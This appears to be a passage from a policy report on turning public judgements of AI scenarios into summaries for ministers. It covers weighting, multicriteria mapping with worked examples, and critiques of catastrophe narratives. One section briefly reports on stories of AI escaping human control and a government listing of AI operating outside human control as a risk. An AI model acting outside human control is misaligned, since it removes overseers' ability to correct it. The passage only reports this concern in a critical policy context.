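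Two countries can give a scenario different average ratings simply because more people use AI in one of them. Suppose that in both countries, AI users rate a scenario 6 for desirability and everyone else rates it 3. If 80 per cent of people use AI in the first country and 20 per cent in the second, the averages are 5.4 and 3.6. Comparing users with users removes the gap. But some people may avoid AI because they dislike it, and adjusting for use would then hide part of public opinion in the second country. It seems best to publish both the overall and the adjusted comparison. The German and Chinese samples compared earlier were too small for this.

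An international average also needs a weight for each country. Pooling the answers without weights is the worst choice, because the result then depends on how many people the organisers recruited in each place. The choice between weighting by population and weighting equally raises the same issues as it does for worldview groups. Equal weights suit a treaty that every government must sign, but in an average of India and Luxembourg they would make one Luxembourger count for as much as about 2,000 Indians. In the four-country survey, Science Park Borås says it weighted the countries equally for a chart about shopping, but doesn't say whether it did so for the map.

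Analysts can calculate the map with both sets of weights and see whether any scenario changes quadrant. If *Common Dividend* is desirable under population weights but undesirable under equal weights, people in small countries probably like it less, perhaps because they expect large countries to control the tax. It would be worth asking them about this before choosing a weight.

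## What kind of summary can policymakers use?

A minister considering an AI law will probably read a few pages about a scenario project, not every map behind it. The same judgements can lead to different advice depending on how those pages present them.

### Four summaries of the same judgements

Suppose a ministry asks three worldview groups of equal size to rate three futures from 0 to 10. The futures are *Quiet Handover*, *Common Dividend* and *Open Workshop*, which is a new story in which anyone can run powerful AI at home and governments set few rules. Each cell gives plausibility first and desirability second.

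| Scenario | Egalitarians | Individualists | Hierarchists | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Quiet Handover* | 8 / 1 | 7 / 8 | 9 / 3 | 8 / 4 |
| *Common Dividend* | 4 / 9 | 2 / 1 | 3 / 5 | 3 / 5 |
| *Open Workshop* | 5 / 7 | 6 / 9 | 4 / 2 | 5 / 6 |

The minister is considering a stand-by rule. Any organisation that lets AI make decisions about people, such as whom to hire, would have to keep enough trained staff to take over if the system failed.

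A single ranking by average desirability puts *Open Workshop* first, *Common Dividend* second and *Quiet Handover* third. The minister can quote it in a speech or use it to decide which future her staff should study next. But it doesn't show that two of the three groups prefer *Common Dividend* to *Open Workshop*, or that hierarchists like *Open Workshop* least. It also gives her no information about the stand-by rule, because people rated futures, not laws.

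In a policy test, analysts work out how the rule would perform in each future. It would help a lot in *Quiet Handover*, because offices could keep running when a supplier's system broke down. It would also help in *Common Dividend*, where the AI tax could pay for the staff. It would fail in *Open Workshop*, because people running hiring agencies from their kitchens would have no staff to put on stand-by. The minister could use these results to improve the rule, perhaps by applying it only to large organisations. But the test leaves out what people want. Individualists give *Quiet Handover* 8 for desirability, so they may see little reason to pay for protection against it. A rule that works in all three futures could also fail in one that the scenarios don't include.

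Researchers could also ask each group which policies it would accept, and on what condition.

| Group | Stand-by rule | Joint tax on AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarians | Yes, if the staff can overrule the AI | Yes |
| Individualists | Yes, if small firms are exempt | No, on any condition |
| Hierarchists | Yes, if inspectors can check every organisation | Yes, if parliament can withdraw from it |

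A conditional statement like this is the closest of the four summaries to a draft law. The minister can see that the rule has broad support and that exempting small firms may clash with inspecting every organisation, so she knows what to negotiate. The European Commission has a workshop format that could help to produce such statements. Knowledge4Policy's *Values & Identities* describes it as a way to see a policy through different value lenses. However, the table doesn't show how large the groups are or how strongly they feel. It also leaves out their reasons, so the minister can't tell whether their agreement is the spurious kind that rests on conflicting forecasts. Some conditions may also be bargaining positions.

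Finally, the ministry could publish the whole map with its disagreements left in. The minister would see that every group finds *Quiet Handover* plausible (scores of 7 to 9), but that their desirability scores range from 1 to 8. She could prepare for that future without first deciding whether it is good, and would know to expect opposition if she promoted it. But the map takes longer to read, and she would still have to decide what to do. It also leaves out people who disagree with their own group unless it includes the spread of scores within each group.

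### The case for several answers

In *Keep it complex*, a 2010 article in *Nature*, the science policy researcher Andy Stirling called for "plural and conditional" advice, which sets out several reasonable interpretations side by side and explains which assumptions, values or interests lead to each. His examples come from energy, toxic substances and genetically modified crops, not AI, but the argument supports the conditional statement and the full map over a single ranking.

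He argues that single answers hide how much experts disagree. He compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many gave a tiny margin of error or none, yet their results differed by many powers of ten. Together, the studies could justify almost any ranking of the technologies, so a government could call almost any choice science-based.

He also thinks advisers treat too many problems as risks. Following the economist Frank Knight, he uses "risk" only where people can measure probabilities, and "uncertainty" where they can't. He adds ignorance, where we don't know what we don't know, and ambiguity, where experts disagree about the question itself. For example, "Is this safe?" and "Is this worse than what we have now?" can have different answers. Disagreement about whether an AI future is desirable is mostly ambiguity.

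Stirling cites the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee to show that plural advice can work. The committee's reports set out members' contrasting recommendations and explain why they differ, but its members also vote to set a single interest rate. A scenario project that reports disagreement without a vote gives a minister less guidance than the committee provides.

### Multicriteria mapping, step by step

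Stirling helped to develop a method for producing this kind of advice, called multicriteria mapping. Researchers usually interview participants one at a time, for about two to three hours. Coburn, Stirling and Bone (2025), in *Multicriteria Mapping Manual*, describe five steps:

1. The interviewer presents a list of core options, which is the same for everyone. The participant can add her own.
2. She names the criteria that matter to her, such as cost or public health. She can also set principles that she refuses to trade off, and any option that breaks one is out. The individualists who reject the joint tax on any condition are applying a principle.
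3. She gives each option a pessimistic and an optimistic score under each criterion, and explains what would have to be true for each score.
4. She gives each criterion a weight. The weight reflects how much the gap between the best and worst options matters, because a big gain in something minor can be worth more than a tiny gain in something important.
5. The software combines scores and weights into a range for each option. She checks whether the result reflects her view, and can go back and change earlier answers.

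Suppose a trade unionist compares the stand-by rule with having no rule, using two criteria.

| Criterion | Stand-by rule | No rule |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping services going if AI fails | 60 to 100 | 0 to 20 |
| Low cost to small firms | 40 to 60 | 70 to 90 |

The software first rescales each score:

rescaled score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Here "lowest" and "highest" are the extreme scores under that criterion. On cost, the rule's scores become 0 and 0.4, and the scores for having no rule become 0.6 and 1. The software then multiplies each rescaled score by the criterion's share of the total weight and adds the results.

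If the unionist cares three times as much about keeping services going, the rule scores 0.45 to 0.85 and having no rule scores 0.15 to 0.40. The rule is better even if everything goes badly for it and well for the alternative. If she cares three times as much about cost, the rule scores 0.15 to 0.55 and having no rule scores 0.45 to 0.80. Having no rule now looks better, but the ranges overlap, so the answer could depend on which assumptions are right.

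A scenario set could supply those assumptions. The unionist might base her pessimistic scores for the rule on *Open Workshop* and her optimistic ones on *Quiet Handover*. The minister could then see which future would change the answer.

Researchers then group participants by perspective, trying several groupings, and compare the results. Coburn and colleagues warn against merging everyone's views into one "bottom line", because treating all participants equally is only one of several reasonable ways to combine them. They do describe how to chart an overall ranking of options and break it down by country. In their example, Greek participants saw one option much more favourably than German, Spanish and British participants did.

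The method takes time, and its manual is written for specialists who are comfortable with numbers, so researchers have to adapt the instructions for the general public. The University of Sussex's *Multi Criteria Mapping* lists past uses on energy, food, obesity and organ transplants, but none on AI. The use closest to judging a scenario set compared competing hydrogen futures.

### The case for a short answer

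In 1999, Stirling and colleagues mapped the views of leading science advisers on GM crops, with funding from the consumer-goods company Unilever. Civil servants told him that results in this form would be "absolutely no use" in policymaking. But the minister responsible, Mo Mowlam, welcomed the results when he finally presented them to her, and he concluded that the obstacle was some of the people around her. This is an account of one meeting by someone who helped to develop the method, and he doesn't report that the meeting changed her decision.

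The officials had a point, because a minister must eventually support a bill or drop it, and a list of reasonable views isn't enough to decide between the two. Civil servants also have an established way to reach an answer. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) recommends a related technique for choosing between options when objectives conflict.

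A more serious worry is that if advisers list five positions as reasonable, a minister can adopt whichever one matches her plans and truthfully say that experts support it. Stirling replies that, in his experience, single definitive answers are the easiest to manipulate, and that advice that offers several views makes political pressure more visible.

The invented ratings show how someone could manipulate a summary that gives a single answer. An official who wants *Open Workshop* to win can average the scores, and one who wants *Common Dividend* to win can count how many groups prefer it. Either can give the minister the result without mentioning the choice of method. With an open list, the minister chooses among the views herself, and others can ask why she rejected the rest. But this works only if the ministry publishes the whole list, because otherwise she could choose without anyone noticing.

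Giving plural advice can also be risky for advisers. Stirling served on the UK's 2003 science review of GM crops, which described gaps in knowledge and differing views. He thinks this helped supporters and critics work together, because neither side had to win. But the review's minutes also recorded covert attempts to damage his career, and by 2010 nobody had repeated this approach.

Officials could put a short answer on the first page and the map of public views after it. Bridging methods are designed to find measures that every group accepts, and the short answer could list these with each group's conditions. A minister with little time could act on the first page, and her critics could use the map to check what it left out.

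### Have scenarios changed decisions?

The Government Office for Science wants departments to use its AI scenarios to stress-test policies, plan for emergencies, spot early warnings and challenge orthodox thinking. It also hopes the scenarios will become a shared baseline across government, and it encourages each policy team to ask what every scenario would mean for its area. The office says departments have used the earlier set widely and that it is in regular demand. But the foreword and introduction to the 2026 set don't name any decision that changed as a result. The office also labels the document "not a statement of policy".

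The European Commission's Joint Research Centre went further in turning scenarios into findings. For *Futures of EU democracy* (Dujardin, Goran and colleagues, 2026), it narrowed more than a thousand signs of change to 62 and grouped these into nine emerging issues, several of them about AI. More than 80 experts then explored the possible consequences in three workshops, and voted on which outcomes were most and least preferable.

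The team combined these outcomes into four scenarios extending to 2050: *AI-Facilitated Direct Democracy*, *Citizen Pushback*, *Technocratic Governance Overreach* and *Big Tech Power Grab*. About 50 people, including business leaders, trade unionists and youth representatives, worked out how decisions would be made in each scenario and how five invented characters with different values would fare. The team then looked for themes common to all four, partly with AI tools, and identified seven tensions for policymakers to keep in mind.

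One of these tensions is between efficient government and citizens' influence. Dujardin and colleagues conclude that efficiency must not come at the expense of meaningful participation. Few people would disagree, so the conclusion is little help to a minister who has to give up some of one to get more of the other. The chapter on the tensions also leaves out which participants leaned toward which side.

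Their more specific proposals came from single scenarios. *Big Tech Power Grab*, for example, led them to propose making companies choose between running a digital marketplace and selling their own products on it. A minister could act on that, but it rests on one scenario whose title is already hostile to the companies. When the study came out, the team was still developing further workshops on what the scenarios mean for existing policies.

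Other evidence is thin. CREW, Scotland's centre of expertise for waters, only trialled multicriteria mapping, including in an interview with its clients. The compromise at the Luxembourg greenbelt workshop is the nearest example, but it is weak evidence.

No published evaluation appears to show that participatory foresight about AI changed a government decision. This effect would be hard to detect, because officials rarely record what they would otherwise have done. A government could test for it by asking policy teams to write down their plans, giving the scenarios to half of the teams at random, and comparing how the two groups' plans changed.

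### Can vivid scenarios narrow the debate?

A scenario can also influence events in ways its writers didn't intend. If a summary reports that everyone finds *Quiet Handover* plausible, a hospital manager who reads it may stop training clerks to work without AI because the skill seems bound to become obsolete. That would make the handover more likely.

Critics have made a related objection to stories in which AI escapes human control and causes a catastrophe. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject, call such stories performative, meaning that telling them has effects of its own. Dramatic language attracts the media, numerical estimates give an impression of precision, and the stories suggest that there is little time to act. Because politicians have limited attention, the critics fear that problems such as the power of large technology companies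 and the use of AI to police vulnerable groups will get less of it.

Bareis and colleagues give examples of these stories influencing politics. In 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated an extinction warning from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The center also helped draft a Californian bill that would have required safety tests and made companies liable for harm. These examples show that the stories reached politicians, but not that they crowded out other concerns. California's governor vetoed the bill, and the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, deals at length with present uses such as hiring and credit scoring.

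The review is more convincing when it criticises the papers' premises. Almost none of them discussed the money, chips, ownership or politics on which any AI future depends. But Bareis and colleagues searched for papers in September 2024, and their suggestion that loss of control is a speculative worry is now harder to defend. In 2026 the Government Office for Science listed AI systems operating outside human control among the risks that could cause significant harm even without dramatic gains in capability.

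Bareis and colleagues accept that speculation can stimulate the imagination and break habits of thought. They object mainly to weak premises and to how quickly speculation affects policy. A scenario set can partly address these objections by placing a catastrophe beside futures in which the main problem is monopoly, surveillance or unemployment. It could also include a story based on the worldview of people who regard talk of extinction as a distraction. Leaving catastrophes out would also steer attention, so it wouldn't make the set neutral.

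This defence fails if the summary leaves out the contrast. A ranking by severity, for example, could put only the catastrophe on the front page. Stirling has a similar concern about "one-track" visions of progress, which make one technological path look inevitable when societies could choose others. Summaries should therefore include what could prevent each scenario, as well as how plausible people find it.

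### What a summary should disclose

The STEPS Centre's *A manifesto for models* (2020) gives advice to people who build mathematical models that suits scenario summaries too: examine the assumptions, avoid spurious precision and acknowledge ignorance. A summary of AI judgements can do this in half a page by answering these questions:

- **Who built the set?** Name the writers, the funders and the worldviews they started from, and list any futures they considered and dropped.
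- **Who judged it?** Give the number of people, how the organisers found them, and whether they represent the public or only the invited stakeholders.
- **What did they judge?** Print the exact questions and scales, and say whether people read full stories or one-line versions.
- **How did the analysts combine the answers?** State the rule and the weight of each group, and say whether another reasonable rule would change the result. For the three invented futures, it would.
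- **What is the date?** Give one date for the writing and another for the judging. The UK government developed its first AI scenarios in 2023 and published them in April 2025, and AI had changed a great deal in between.
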